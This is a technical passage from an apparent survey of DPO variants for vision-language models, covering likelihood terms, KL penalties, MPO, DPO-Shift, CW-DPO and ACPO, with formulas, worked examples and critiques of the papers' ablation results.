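The model can also lower the loss without restoring the likelihood of the chosen answer. With a $\lambda$ of 1, rewards of −2 for the chosen answer and −7 for the rejected one give a loss of 0.05, the same as rewards of +2 and −1. A larger $\lambda$ makes this harder. With a $\lambda$ of 5, the rejected reward would have to fall to −15 to give the same loss. But a low DPO-Positive loss still doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer has kept its likelihood.

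### A likelihood term

A likelihood term is the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen answer, usually divided by its length in tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lik}} = -\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q)$$

A likelihood term with weight $w$ adds $\eta\beta\,\frac{w}{\beta|y_w|}\,g_w$ to the update. The coefficient doesn't depend on the reward, so it stays the same however much the answer's reward has risen. The gradient $g_w$ shrinks only as the model comes to predict each token of the answer with near certainty.

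This matters most for off-policy answers, which can still be unlikely when the anchor has almost stopped pushing. A likelihood term keeps raising them.

Dividing by length makes the term much stronger for short answers. DPO's own push has a coefficient of 0.5 at the first step. With a beta of 0.1 and a weight of 1, the likelihood term compares with it as follows:

| Length of the chosen answer | Coefficient of the likelihood term |
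|---|---|
| 1 token | 10 |
| 20 tokens | 0.5 |
| 100 tokens | 0.1 |
| 300 tokens | 0.033 |

Training on the combined loss is almost entirely supervised for one-word answers, but for long descriptions the likelihood term is at first a small correction to DPO. A developer whose dataset mixes the two may want to give the likelihood term a lower weight on short answers.

The main drawback is that the term trains the model to reproduce everything about the chosen answer, including its wording, length, format and mistakes. If another model or a person wrote the answer, the trained model drifts towards that writer's style. This problem is smaller when the reference model wrote the chosen answers, because the term then keeps the model near its starting point, by the KL identity given earlier.

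### A token-by-token KL penalty

Developers can also penalize the divergence directly. At every position in the chosen answer, the penalty compares the two models' probabilities for the next token, over the whole vocabulary:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \alpha\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid m,q,y_{w,<k})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid m,q,y_{w,<k})\big)$$

The penalty's gradient changes the score of each token $z$ in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \pi_\theta(z)$, raising it for tokens that have lost probability and lowering it for tokens that have gained probability. The penalty therefore counteracts both decreases and increases in the likelihood of the chosen answer.

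Unlike the reward anchor, the KL penalty also depends on how the model distributes probability among the other words. Suppose the chosen answer continues with "dog", and the reference model gives "dog" probability 0.6, "cat" 0.3 and "fox" 0.1. One trained model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45. The anchor term is the same for both trained models because both give "dog" the same probability. The KL divergence is 0.02 for the first and 0.50 for the second, which has moved most of the probability of "cat" to "fox".

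The KL penalty also protects the reference model's mistakes. If the reference model gives "fork" a high probability because forks usually go with plates, the penalty resists any update that lowers that probability. A strong KL penalty can therefore preserve the language prior that preference training is supposed to correct.

The KL penalty also takes more computation than the other terms. The implicit reward needs one log-probability per answer from the reference model, which a developer can store before training. The KL penalty needs the reference model's full distribution at every position. For an answer of 300 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, that is 45 million numbers, so in practice the reference model has to run alongside the trained one.

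### Comparing the terms with the anchor

The table shows the extra push that each term puts on the chosen answer. In the same units, DPO's own push is 0.5 at the first step and 0.05 at a margin of 3.

| Added term | Chosen reward −2 | Chosen reward 0 | Chosen reward +4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward anchor, delta 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda$ = 1, margin 3 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Likelihood term, weight 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
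| KL penalty, $\alpha$ = 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | −0.10 |

The figures assume a beta of 0.1 and a chosen answer of 100 tokens. The KL row also assumes that the reference model gave each chosen token a probability of 0.5 and that the gain or loss is spread evenly over the tokens. The zero in that row holds only if every token has kept its original probability. If some tokens have gained and others have lost, the chosen reward can still be zero, but the penalty acts on both.

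The likelihood term is weaker than the anchor up to a chosen reward of about 2.2 and stronger above it. At these settings, the anchor is the stronger remedy for a fall in the chosen answer's likelihood during the first few hundred steps. The likelihood term is better suited to getting the model to write an unlikely answer.

### Mixed preference optimization

The best-known use of a likelihood term in vision-language models is mixed preference optimization (MPO). Wang, Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one behind mDPO) presented it in November 2024 in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*. They developed it to improve step-by-step reasoning in InternVL2, an open family of vision-language models, and built a dataset of about three million preference pairs for this purpose.

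For questions with a known answer, they sampled up to 32 solutions from InternVL2 models and paired correct ones with incorrect ones. For open questions, they used a model's own answer as the chosen one. To make the rejected answer, they deleted the second half of the chosen one and had the model complete it without the image, so the ending came from the model's language prior.

After training with DPO alone, 16.4 percent of the 8-billion-parameter model's responses were gibberish or repetition with no extractable answer. In one example, the model reached its conclusion and then printed empty numbered steps until it hit the length limit. The share was 0.4 percent with a likelihood term added to DPO and 0.3 percent with the full MPO loss.

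Wang, Chen and colleagues link the repetition to likelihood displacement. They report that the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell during preference training, although the chosen answer became more likely relative to the rejected one. They give no measurements of the fall, so their evidence for the link is that the likelihood term removed the repetition. OPA-DPO also became more prone to endless repetition without its anchor, which is consistent with this link.

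The MPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{lik}}$$

The middle term comes from binary classifier optimization (BCO), a method for learning from single answers that users have marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

### How BCO sets delta

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the implicit reward as the output of a classifier that separates good answers from bad ones. In MPO, the loss for one pair is

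$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} = -\log\sigma(r_w - \delta) - \log\sigma\big(-(r_l - \delta)\big)$$

The first half has the same form as the reward anchor. The second half pushes the rejected reward below the same value. The original method also reweights the thumbs-down answers, because users may give thumbs-down on different kinds of questions than thumbs-up. MPO omits the reweighting because every question in its data has both a chosen and a rejected answer.

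Delta, however, has a different role in BCO than in the anchor. Jung and colleagues prove that the BCO loss is always larger than the DPO loss, so that lowering it also lowers an upper limit on the DPO loss. With $x = r_w - \delta$ and $y = \delta - r_l$, the proof compares

$$(1+e^{-x})(1+e^{-y}) = 1 + e^{-(x+y)} + e^{-x} + e^{-y}$$

with $1 + e^{-(x+y)}$, whose logarithm is the DPO loss. The extra amount, $e^{-x} + e^{-y}$, is smallest when delta lies halfway between the two rewards. They therefore set delta to the midpoint between the average reward of the good answers and that of the bad ones, and keep a moving average of it during training.

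This midpoint moves down when both rewards fall:

| Average chosen reward | Average rejected reward | BCO's delta | BCO loss | Anchor loss, delta 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −1 | +0.5 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| −3 | −6 | −4.5 | 0.40 | 3.05 |

BCO gives both outcomes the same loss, so it sets no lower bound on the chosen reward. It does push up the rewards of individual chosen answers that are below the midpoint. Because the moving average trails the current rewards, it also briefly resists a sudden fall.

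The likelihood term is therefore the only part of MPO that counteracts a steady fall in both rewards, and its effect on a single pair is modest. In the pairs with a known answer, the chosen answers average 300 tokens. At the first step, the chosen answer of such a pair loses likelihood if $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds 1.07 times $|g_w|^2$, compared with 2 times for mDPO's anchor. At a margin of 3, MPO's factor is about 1.45.

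This small term still removed nearly all the broken outputs. One possible reason is that the likelihood gradients from different pairs all push the model towards complete, fluent answers, while the preference gradients partly cancel each other across pairs. The likelihood term also acts on text where DPO has no effect. In the open-question pairs, the first half of both answers is identical, so DPO's gradients on that half cancel out.

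### MPO's ablations

Wang, Chen and colleagues compared losses by training InternVL2-8B on pairs made from M3CoT, a benchmark of reasoning questions about images. The untrained model scored 59.3 percent when it answered directly and 57.0 percent when it reasoned step by step. The table lists both accuracies for six preference losses, each with and without a likelihood term.

| Preference loss | Without likelihood term: direct, step by step | With likelihood term: direct, step by step |
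|---|---|---|
| DPO | 75.8, 72.7 | 76.4, 78.9 |
| RobustDPO (DPO corrected for wrong labels) | 75.1, 74.2 | 76.5, 78.0 |
| cDPO (another correction for wrong labels) | 76.2, 76.8 | 71.6, 74.2 |
| AOT (compares distributions of rewards) | 76.7, 76.0 | 76.3, 78.0 |
| BCO | 78.1, 78.4 | 77.4, 78.4 |
| DPO and BCO | 77.5, 78.5 | 77.7, 79.1 (MPO) |

The likelihood term clearly helped DPO. Without it, the model did worse when it reasoned step by step than when it answered directly, and with it the model did better when it reasoned. The effect was not uniform across methods, although the paper describes the term as key to step-by-step reasoning for DPO and its variants. With the term, cDPO's step-by-step accuracy fell by 2.6 points, and BCO reached 78.4 percent without it. Adding BCO to DPO recovered most of the lost accuracy by itself, and the likelihood term then added another 0.6 points. BCO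 sets no minimum for the chosen reward, so its benefit must come from something else.

For DPO, step-by-step accuracy also rose by only 6.2 points, although the share of unreadable responses fell by 16. If both figures come from the same test, many of the newly readable responses must have been wrong, or the model must have started missing some questions it had answered correctly before.

A run that updated the reference model every few steps scored 66.8 percent with step-by-step reasoning, about six points below standard DPO. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the reference model should stay frozen.

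The likelihood term does not account for most of the improvement over the untrained model. Supervised training on the chosen answers alone reached 68.5 percent with step-by-step reasoning, about ten points below MPO. Results were best when the likelihood term had a weight of 1. At 0.01, the model again did worse when it reasoned than when it answered directly.

On the full dataset, MPO scored higher than both DPO plus a likelihood term and BCO plus a likelihood term on two of eight benchmarks, both in mathematics. Its largest lead was on MathVision, where it scored 25.7 percent against 23.4 for the DPO version and 18.8 for the BCO version, which fell below the untrained model's 20.4. On the hallucination benchmark POPE, MPO scored 88.1, the DPO version 87.6 and the BCO version 88.5. These differences are too small and too mixed to show that MPO's extra BCO term is worth including. A developer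 who wants the simplest version of the remedy can start with DPO and a likelihood term.

### Released models and online reinforcement learning

Chris, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork R1V2*, used MPO to train an open reasoning model released that April. The model joins a vision encoder from the InternVL family to QwQ-32B, a text-only model with strong reasoning. They skipped the usual supervised training on example conversations because it can weaken the reasoning that later reinforcement learning builds on. The preferences for MPO came from a reward model that can judge answers about images. They report that the MPO stage substantially reduced repetitive reasoning and overthinking.

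MPO still includes the supervised loss, as its likelihood term. Wang, Chen and colleagues also blame supervised training for poor reasoning, and they anticipate the objection that their own method uses it. They answer that the term has the same form as supervised training but a different purpose, which is to stop the probability of the chosen answers from falling while DPO separates them from the rejected ones. The term's gradient is the same in both uses, so their argument depends on the other losses used with it and on who wrote the chosen answers.

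After MPO, Chris and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of online reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a reward function scores them. The update then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. GRPO has no fixed chosen answer whose likelihood could fall.

GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, because their scores don't differ. Chris and colleagues found this especially limiting after MPO. The share of useful samples fell from about 60 percent at the start to under 40 percent later, so they stored useful samples and reused them. They also observed that emphasizing visual reasoning too strongly increased hallucination.

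The InternVL series took a similar path. InternVL3 (April 2025) ended its training with MPO, and InternVL3.5 (August 2025) added GRPO after MPO. Both families kept the stage with the likelihood term and added online reinforcement learning after it. Two families are a small sample of the open models released since then.

### Rewarding only the words that differ

A KL penalty is most useful with losses that ignore most of the answer. Sarkar and Etemad (2025), in *Self-alignment of Large Video Language Models with Refined Regularized Preference Optimization*, introduced one such loss, RRPO, for models that answer questions about videos. They masked parts of a video and shuffled its frames, collected the wrong answers that the model then gave, and matched each wrong phrase with the correct one. The loss compares only these phrases:

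$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{i}\big[r_\theta(y_w^{(i)}) - r_\theta(y_l^{(i)})\big]\Big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $y_w^{(i)}$ and $y_l^{(i)}$ are the $i$-th pair of differing phrases, each scored in the context of its own answer. (The paper's formula has a minus sign in front of the KL term, which would reward divergence. Its explanation makes clear that the term is a penalty.)

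In the earlier example of the dog and the cat on the red sofa, RRPO rewards only "dog" and penalizes only "cat", so it doesn't push down the probability of "sofa" as DPO did. The probabilities of the shared words can still change because they depend on the same parameters, but the KL penalty limits that change.

Without the penalty, Sarkar and Etemad argue, the model could learn to produce short, incomplete answers that contain the right phrases and little else. They tested this on LongVU, a 7-billion-parameter video model:

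| Loss | Average gain over the untrained model on four benchmarks | VideoHallucer (untrained: 39.2) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.7 | 40.9 |
| Rewards on differing phrases, no KL penalty | +0.6 | 39.1 |
| Rewards on the whole answer, with KL penalty | +1.7 | 43.0 |
| RRPO | +2.5 | 44.0 |

Rewarding only the differing phrases was no better than DPO, and slightly worse on the hallucination benchmark VideoHallucer. Most of the gain came from the penalty. After training, the divergence from the reference model was about 1 with RRPO and 20 with DPO, although RRPO used a higher learning rate. Low divergence alone was not enough, since two other methods ended with almost the same divergence as RRPO but gained only 0.7 and 0.8 points.

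Sarkar and Etemad also argue that RRPO has smaller gradients than DPO because fewer tokens contribute to the preference term. This is plausible, but their proof compares only upper bounds on the gradients, which do not determine their actual sizes. They further claim that the KL penalty always makes the total gradient smaller. This does not follow, because the penalty's gradient is zero at the first step and can later point in the same direction as the preference term's gradient.

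### FIRE-MPO and the two KL directions

FIRE-MPO, from *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, June 2026), applies the same idea to medical images. Its chosen and rejected answers differ only in a few clinically important words, such as "left" and "right". To make each pair, another model edits the trained model's own answer as little as possible.

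The loss has three parts. The first is RRPO's comparison of the differing phrases. The second repeats the comparison with the image region that supports the answer covered in noise, and reverses the preference, so the model learns not to give the correct answer when the evidence for it is missing. This part has a weight of 0.1. The third is a KL penalty in both directions:

$$\alpha\sum_k\Big[\mu\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big) + (1-\mu)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big]$$

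with an $\alpha$ of 0.01 and a $\mu$ of 0.5. Both divergences are between the next-token distributions at position $k$. The one with the reference model first is the forward KL, which RRPO also uses, and the other is the reverse KL.

The two react to different changes. Suppose the reference model gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.49 each and "upper" 0.02:

| Trained model's probabilities (left, right, upper) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
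|---|---|---|
| 0.979, 0.001, 0.020 (has dropped "right") | 2.70 | 0.67 |
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 (has raised an unlikely word) | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The forward KL is large when the model gives very little probability to a word that is plausible under the reference model. The reverse KL increases more than the forward KL when the model gives high probability to a word that is unlikely under the reference model. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues use the forward KL to preserve the original model's variety and general knowledge, but note that by itself it makes new medical concepts harder to learn. They use the reverse KL to suppress attractive but wrong words, and warn that by itself it leads to repetitive answers.

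Their ablation on HuatuoGPT-Vision, a 7-billion-parameter medical model, gave these scores on two medical question sets (SLAKE and VQA-RAD) and on IU-Xray, where the model writes chest X-ray reports. The IU-Xray figure is the GREEN score, which measures a report's clinical correctness.

| KL penalty | SLAKE | VQA-RAD | IU-Xray | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.40 | 60.75 | 58.42 | 61.52 |
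| Reverse only | 66.35 | 59.65 | 80.98 | 68.99 |
| Forward only | 65.97 | 59.65 | 78.84 | 68.15 |
| Both | 68.14 | 60.31 | 80.70 | 69.72 |

Removing the penalty entirely lowered the IU-Xray score by 22.28 points, leaving the model 13 points below the 71.55 it scored before training. Scores did not collapse like this on the question benchmarks, and on VQA-RAD the version without a penalty scored highest. Long reports contain many words that the phrase rewards don't cover, so more text can drift.

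The paper attributes the drop on IU-Xray to the missing forward KL, but its results don't support this. The score with the reverse KL alone was 80.98, slightly higher than with both. Either direction was enough to prevent the collapse, and using both raised the average by only 0.7 points over the reverse KL alone.

The ablation may also have changed more than the penalty, because its scores without a KL term are identical to those the paper reports for Mask-DPO, a baseline that lacks both the KL term and the term with the corrupted image. The missing image term probably matters little on IU-Xray, where a version without it scored 81.79. More seriously, the collapse appeared in only one of the two models tested. On Qwen3-VL-4B, a general-purpose model, Mask-DPO scored 75.11, higher than both the untrained model (72.18) and RRPO (73.27). The penalty was therefore necessary to make phrase-level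 rewards usable on HuatuoGPT-Vision but not on Qwen3-VL, although Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues describe it as necessary in general.

Their experiments also show a drawback of learning from chosen answers written in a different style from the model's own. Medical datasets often use the short reference answers written for supervised training as the chosen answers. After DPO on such pairs, the model copied the length of the references and ranked the pairs more accurately, but its medical accuracy did not improve. In one chest X-ray example, the original model wrote a paragraph and the DPO-trained model answered "No". A likelihood term on the same references would push the model further toward their short style, most strongly for the shortest answers, while a KL penalty works against this.

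With one loss, overall accuracy on SLAKE was 56.6 percent when pairs mixed the two styles, 62.1 percent when both answers followed the short reference style, and 63.6 percent when both followed the model's own. On VQA-RAD, the short style gave the highest accuracy, 61.2 percent, compared with 58.1 percent for the model's own style and 57.4 percent for mixed pairs. A developer who plans to add a likelihood term could therefore first rewrite the chosen answers, either by minimally editing the model's own answers or by writing them in the style the finished model should use.

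The paper is inconsistent about which words the KL penalty covers. The formula sums the divergence over the whole answer, but the pseudocode applies it only to the differing phrases. The formula's version protects the surrounding text, which the phrase rewards ignore. The pseudocode's version acts only on the words the preference loss is meant to change, so the surrounding text has no direct protection. The formula's version is the better starting point for reimplementing the method on long answers, because the argument for adding the penalty depends on it.

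## Weakening the push against the rejected answer

Instead of adding a term to the DPO loss, a developer can multiply the rejected reward by a coefficient $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_\alpha = -\log\sigma\big(r_w - \alpha\, r_l\big)$$

One gradient step then changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\beta\, s_\alpha\,(g_w - \alpha\, g_l), \qquad s_\alpha = 1-\sigma(r_w - \alpha r_l)$$

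Training on a preference pair lowers the likelihood of that pair's chosen answer only if $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $|g_w|^2/\alpha$. This threshold is about $1.05|g_w|^2$ when $\alpha = 0.95$ and $2|g_w|^2$ when $\alpha = 0.5$.

At the first step, DPO with the reward anchor moves the parameters along $2g_w - g_l$, and a coefficient of 0.5 moves them half as far in the same direction. With a coefficient of 0, the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(r_w)$, which is the anchor alone with a delta of zero.

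The drawback is a smaller margin. The table uses the hardest of the earlier cases, where the chosen gradient has length 3, the rejected one has length 5 and their similarity is 0.8. The changes are in the same units as before.

| Coefficient | Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −3 | −13 | +10 |
| 0.95 | −2.4 | −11.8 | +9.4 |
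| 0.75 | 0 | −6.8 | +6.8 |
| 0.5 | +3 | −0.5 | +3.5 |
| 0.3 | +5.4 | +4.5 | +0.9 |
| 0 | +9 | +12 | −3 |

A coefficient below 1 makes the loss depend on the level of the two rewards as well as their difference. With a coefficient of 0.95, rewards of +2 and −1 give a loss of 0.051, while rewards of −3 and −6, which also differ by 3, give 0.065. With 0.5, the losses are 0.08 and 0.69. The loss still sets no lower limit on the chosen reward, because even at 0.5 the model can leave that reward at −3 and bring the loss back to 0.05 by lowering the rejected reward from −6 to −12.

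### Is DPO biased towards the rejected answer?

Several papers justify a weaker push on the rejected answer by arguing that DPO's gradient is larger on that answer than on the chosen one. In the example in *AdaDPO* (2026), a model assigns a probability of 0.10 to the chosen answer and 0.02 to the rejected one, so the gradient on the chosen answer is a fifth as large as on the rejected one. *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* (2024) derives the same ratio for vision-language training, and *Rethinking DPO* attributes the imbalance to the shape of the logarithm.

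These ratios are derivatives with respect to the two probabilities, but training changes the model's parameters. The derivative with respect to a probability $p$ contains a factor of $1/p$, while the gradient of $p$ with respect to the parameters contains a factor of $p$, so the two cancel. DPO therefore gives $g_w$ and $g_l$ equal weight in the parameter update, and the rejected answer dominates only when $g_l$ is longer than $g_w$.

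*AdaDPO* also distinguishes this imbalance from likelihood displacement. Displacement concerns the level of both likelihoods, while the imbalance concerns how fast they change relative to each other, so a method that corrects one may not correct the other.

### DPO-Shift: a coefficient set in advance

Yang and colleagues use the loss above with a coefficient they call $f(\lambda)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}} = -\log\sigma\big(r_w - f(\lambda)\, r_l\big), \qquad 0 < f(\lambda) < 1$$

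The coefficient is either fixed or changes linearly between a minimum and 1 during training. It multiplies the rejected reward, although some later descriptions call it an offset. At the first step, when the rejected reward is zero, the loss is therefore the same as under DPO, and only the gradient differs.

Their main theorem compares one update under DPO-Shift with one under DPO from the same starting point. The difference in the chosen answer's log-probability is proportional to

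$$(1 - f)\; g_w \cdot g_l$$

and the difference in a smoothed version of the preference accuracy is proportional to

$$(1 - f)\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - |g_l|^2\big)$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, DPO-Shift leaves the chosen answer more likely than DPO would. If the rejected gradient is also long, the margin ends up smaller than under DPO. Yang and colleagues measured both effects on UltraFeedback test pairs with a supervised fine-tuned Llama 3-8B. The chosen answer was more likely in 71.4 percent of the pairs, and the margin was smaller in 81.7 percent.

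The theorem describes how DPO-Shift differs from DPO, so it does not show that the chosen answer is more likely after training than before. The theorem is also exact only when the two losses weight a pair equally, as they do at the first step. Once the rejected reward is negative, DPO-Shift weights the pair more heavily than DPO does.

In the remaining 28.6 percent of pairs, the theorem implies that a coefficient above 1 would help both the chosen likelihood and the margin. Yang and colleagues tried a fixed coefficient of 1.05 on the whole dataset, and the model soon produced unreadable text. This is probably because, with a coefficient above 1, the loss falls whenever both answers lose the same amount of reward, so the model can keep lowering it by making everything in the data unlikely. They leave testing a separate coefficient for each pair to future work.

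*GAW-PO* (2026) replaces the rejected answer's log-ratio with a weighted sum of its tokens' log-ratios, and gives less weight to tokens whose penalty it estimates to interfere with preferred behaviour. No token receives a larger penalty than under DPO. For the captions about the dog and the cat on the red sofa, such weights could keep the full penalty on "cat" and remove it from "sofa", which a single coefficient for the whole answer cannot do.

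Yang and colleagues tested 16 settings on MT-Bench, a set of text-only conversation questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives a selection.

| Coefficient | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| Rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Low coefficients clearly hurt performance. Differences among the higher ones look like noise. Of the 16 settings, seven beat DPO on Llama and three did on Qwen, and the score on Llama dropped by 0.3 between coefficients of 0.9 and 0.95. The setting that scored best on Llama did worse than DPO on Qwen.

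DPO-Shift did better in a second comparison, in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model chose between answers from DPO-Shift and DPO. With coefficients close to 1, DPO-Shift won consistently. However, the judge received the dataset's reference answer and considered how close each response came to it. This partly favors DPO-Shift, which is designed to keep the chosen answers likely.

Anyone who trains with a coefficient on the rejected reward should still log the unscaled margin, $r_w - r_l$. The loss depends on $r_w - \alpha r_l$, so a preference accuracy computed from that difference is not the share of pairs where the chosen reward is higher.

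### CW-DPO: a weight that falls with the rejected answer's likelihood

A fixed coefficient treats a rejected answer that the model would never write in the same way as one that it writes often. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, call the former "easy negatives" and blame them for the squeezing effect, in which pushing down unlikely answers concentrates probability on the ones the model already favours. Their method, cooling-weighted DPO (CW-DPO), lowers the coefficient as the rejected answer becomes unlikely:

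$$w_c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell_\theta(y_l) - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CW}} = -\log\sigma\big(r_w - w_c\, r_l\big)$$

Here $\bar\ell_\theta(y_l)$ is the average log-probability per token of the rejected answer under the trained model. The earlier preprint, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, uses a default floor of −3 and a default $\tau$ of 1. With these values, an answer whose tokens have a typical probability of 5 percent receives a weight of 0.5. Calculating the weight adds almost no computation, because DPO already computes the log-probability.

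The weight depends on the rejected answer's current likelihood, not on how far that likelihood has fallen. An off-policy rejected answer that was unlikely from the start therefore receives a low weight at the first training step.

The next table follows one pair through training, assuming a beta of 0.1 and a chosen reward of +0.5. The rejected caption has 20 tokens, with an average log-probability of −1 under the reference model. Pushes are in the units used earlier, in which DPO's push starts at 0.5.

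| Average log-probability per rejected token | Rejected reward | Weight $w_c$ | CW-DPO: push on chosen, on rejected | DPO: push on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.38, 0.33 | 0.38 |
| −3 | −4 | 0.50 | 0.08, 0.04 | 0.01 |
| −5 | −8 | 0.12 | 0.19, 0.02 | 0.0002 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the weight as nullifying the gradient from easy negatives. In the last row, the push on the rejected answer is only about a tenth of the push on the chosen one, but it is still far larger than under DPO, whose own weight is almost zero at a margin of 8.5. Shrinking the rejected reward lowers the argument of the sigmoid, so the pair contributes to training again, and most of the renewed push goes to the chosen answer. At this beta, CW-DPO works mainly by continuing to train on the chosen answer, much like the reward anchor.

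With a beta of 0.01, the same log-probabilities in the last row give a DPO push of 0.30 and a CW-DPO push on the rejected answer of 0.06. At this beta, the weight weakens the push as described, since DPO's own push has barely begun to fade.

An implementation also has to treat $w_c$ as a constant when it computes gradients, as Zhang and colleagues do in their derivation. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by making a very unlikely rejected answer more likely again, because that would raise that answer's weight.

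Before the preference stage, Zhang and colleagues run a supervised stage that is meant to smooth the model's probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT-C}} = -\log\pi_\theta(y_w) + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; C + \log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

averaged over a batch, with a $\lambda$ of 0.1 and a $C$ of 4. They explain the second term as preventing the model from suppressing rejected answers too much. The formula does the opposite. The penalty is positive when rejected answers are likely, it pushes their probability down, and it disappears once they are unlikely enough. Someone who wants the smoothing that the text describes would have to reverse the sign or penalize low entropy directly.

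Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B on image captions, using 75 percent of the data for the supervised stage and 25 percent for the preference stage. GPT-4o made each rejected caption by changing the chosen one slightly. The results are averages over five runs.

| Test | Supervised training | DPO | CW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions, CIDEr | 136.5 | 136.9 | 142.6 |
| COCO captions, SPICE | 24.3 | 24.0 | 25.8 |
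| NoCaps captions, CIDEr | 120.4 | 118.9 | 123.6 |
| MMMU, accuracy | 71.8 | 71.1 | 74.6 |
| MMBench, accuracy | 86.2 | 84.9 | 89.6 |

None of these tests measures hallucination. CIDEr scores the overlap between a caption and human-written ones. SPICE comes closer because it compares the objects, attributes and relations they mention, but a caption can score higher by covering more of the references without inventing less. MMMU and MMBench are general question sets. CW-DPO therefore captions better than DPO in this experiment, but its effect on hallucination is unknown.

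Most of the gain on COCO comes from the supervised stage, which alone brought the model to 140.7 on CIDEr, 3.8 points above DPO. Adding the preference stage raised the score to 141.5 with a constant weight and 142.6 with the cooling weight. Zhang and colleagues give 0.7 and 1.0 as examples of the constant but report only one constant-weight result, so it is unclear whether the cooling weight is being compared with plain DPO or with a fixed shift. Focal-DPO, which shrinks the whole loss on easy pairs, scored 140.5 after the same supervised stage, no better than the supervised stage alone.

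In the preprint, CW-DPO again beat DPO by about five CIDEr points (140.8 against 135.5) when the model itself wrote the rejected captions. Varying the floor between −5 and −2 changed the score by less than one point.

To test the explanation, Zhang and colleagues measured how far training moved the model's predictions on 1,000 held-out examples. The total variation distance from the starting model, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1, was about 0.45 after DPO and 0.15 after CW-DPO. DPO often put more than 80 percent of the probability on the top token, compared with 50 to 60 percent for CW-DPO. This is good evidence of less squeezing, but neither result shows whether the chosen captions became more or less likely.

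### ACPO: a coefficient computed from rewards and lengths

Huang and colleagues designed asymmetric constrained preference optimization (ACPO) specifically to stop the chosen reward from falling in vision-language models. Their method sets a target for the margin that grows with the length of the two answers:

$$T = \delta\,\big(|y_w| + |y_l|\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\delta$ is 0.1. (They write the target as $\tau$, and this $\delta$ is unrelated to the anchor's delta.) They then solve for the coefficient that would make the scaled margin equal to the target:

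$$r_w - \alpha\, r_l = T \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha^* = \frac{r_w - T}{r_l}$$

The method limits this value to the range from 0 to 1, treats it as a constant when computing gradients, and puts it into the usual loss:

$$\hat\alpha = \min\big(1, \max(0, \alpha^*)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ACPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(r_w - \hat\alpha\, r_l\big)$$

In the experiments, Huang and colleagues narrowed the range to 0.3 to 0.95.

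Suppose the chosen reward is 10, the rejected reward is −20, and both answers have 100 tokens. The target is $0.1 \times 200 = 20$, and the coefficient is $(10-20)/(-20) = 0.5$, so the push on the rejected answer is half the push on the chosen one. If the chosen reward were 2 and the rejected reward −6, the margin would be 8, short of the target. The formula would give a coefficient of 3, which the limit would reduce to 0.95, almost plain DPO.

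With a beta of 0.1, a target of 20 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 200. If each answer has 100 tokens and the reference model gave the chosen tokens a typical probability of 0.5, the chosen answer could contribute at most 69, even if the model became certain of every token. The rejected answer would have to supply at least 131, so its tokens would have to become about 3.7 times less likely on average. The method is intended to prevent excessive suppression of the rejected answer, but the coefficient starts to fall only after that answer has been suppressed a good deal.

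### What separates ACPO from a fixed coefficient

Huang and colleagues argue that the falling coefficient protects the chosen answer. Although they do not derive it, their formulas imply that for long answers the coefficient changes only after the pair has stopped contributing to training.

When the coefficient lies inside its limits, the argument of the sigmoid is $r_w - \alpha^* r_l$, which equals the target by construction. The pair's weight is then $1-\sigma(T)$, whatever its rewards are:

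| Length of each answer | Target | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 10 tokens | 2 | 0.12 |
| 20 tokens | 4 | 0.018 |
| 50 tokens | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 100 tokens | 20 | 0.000000002 |

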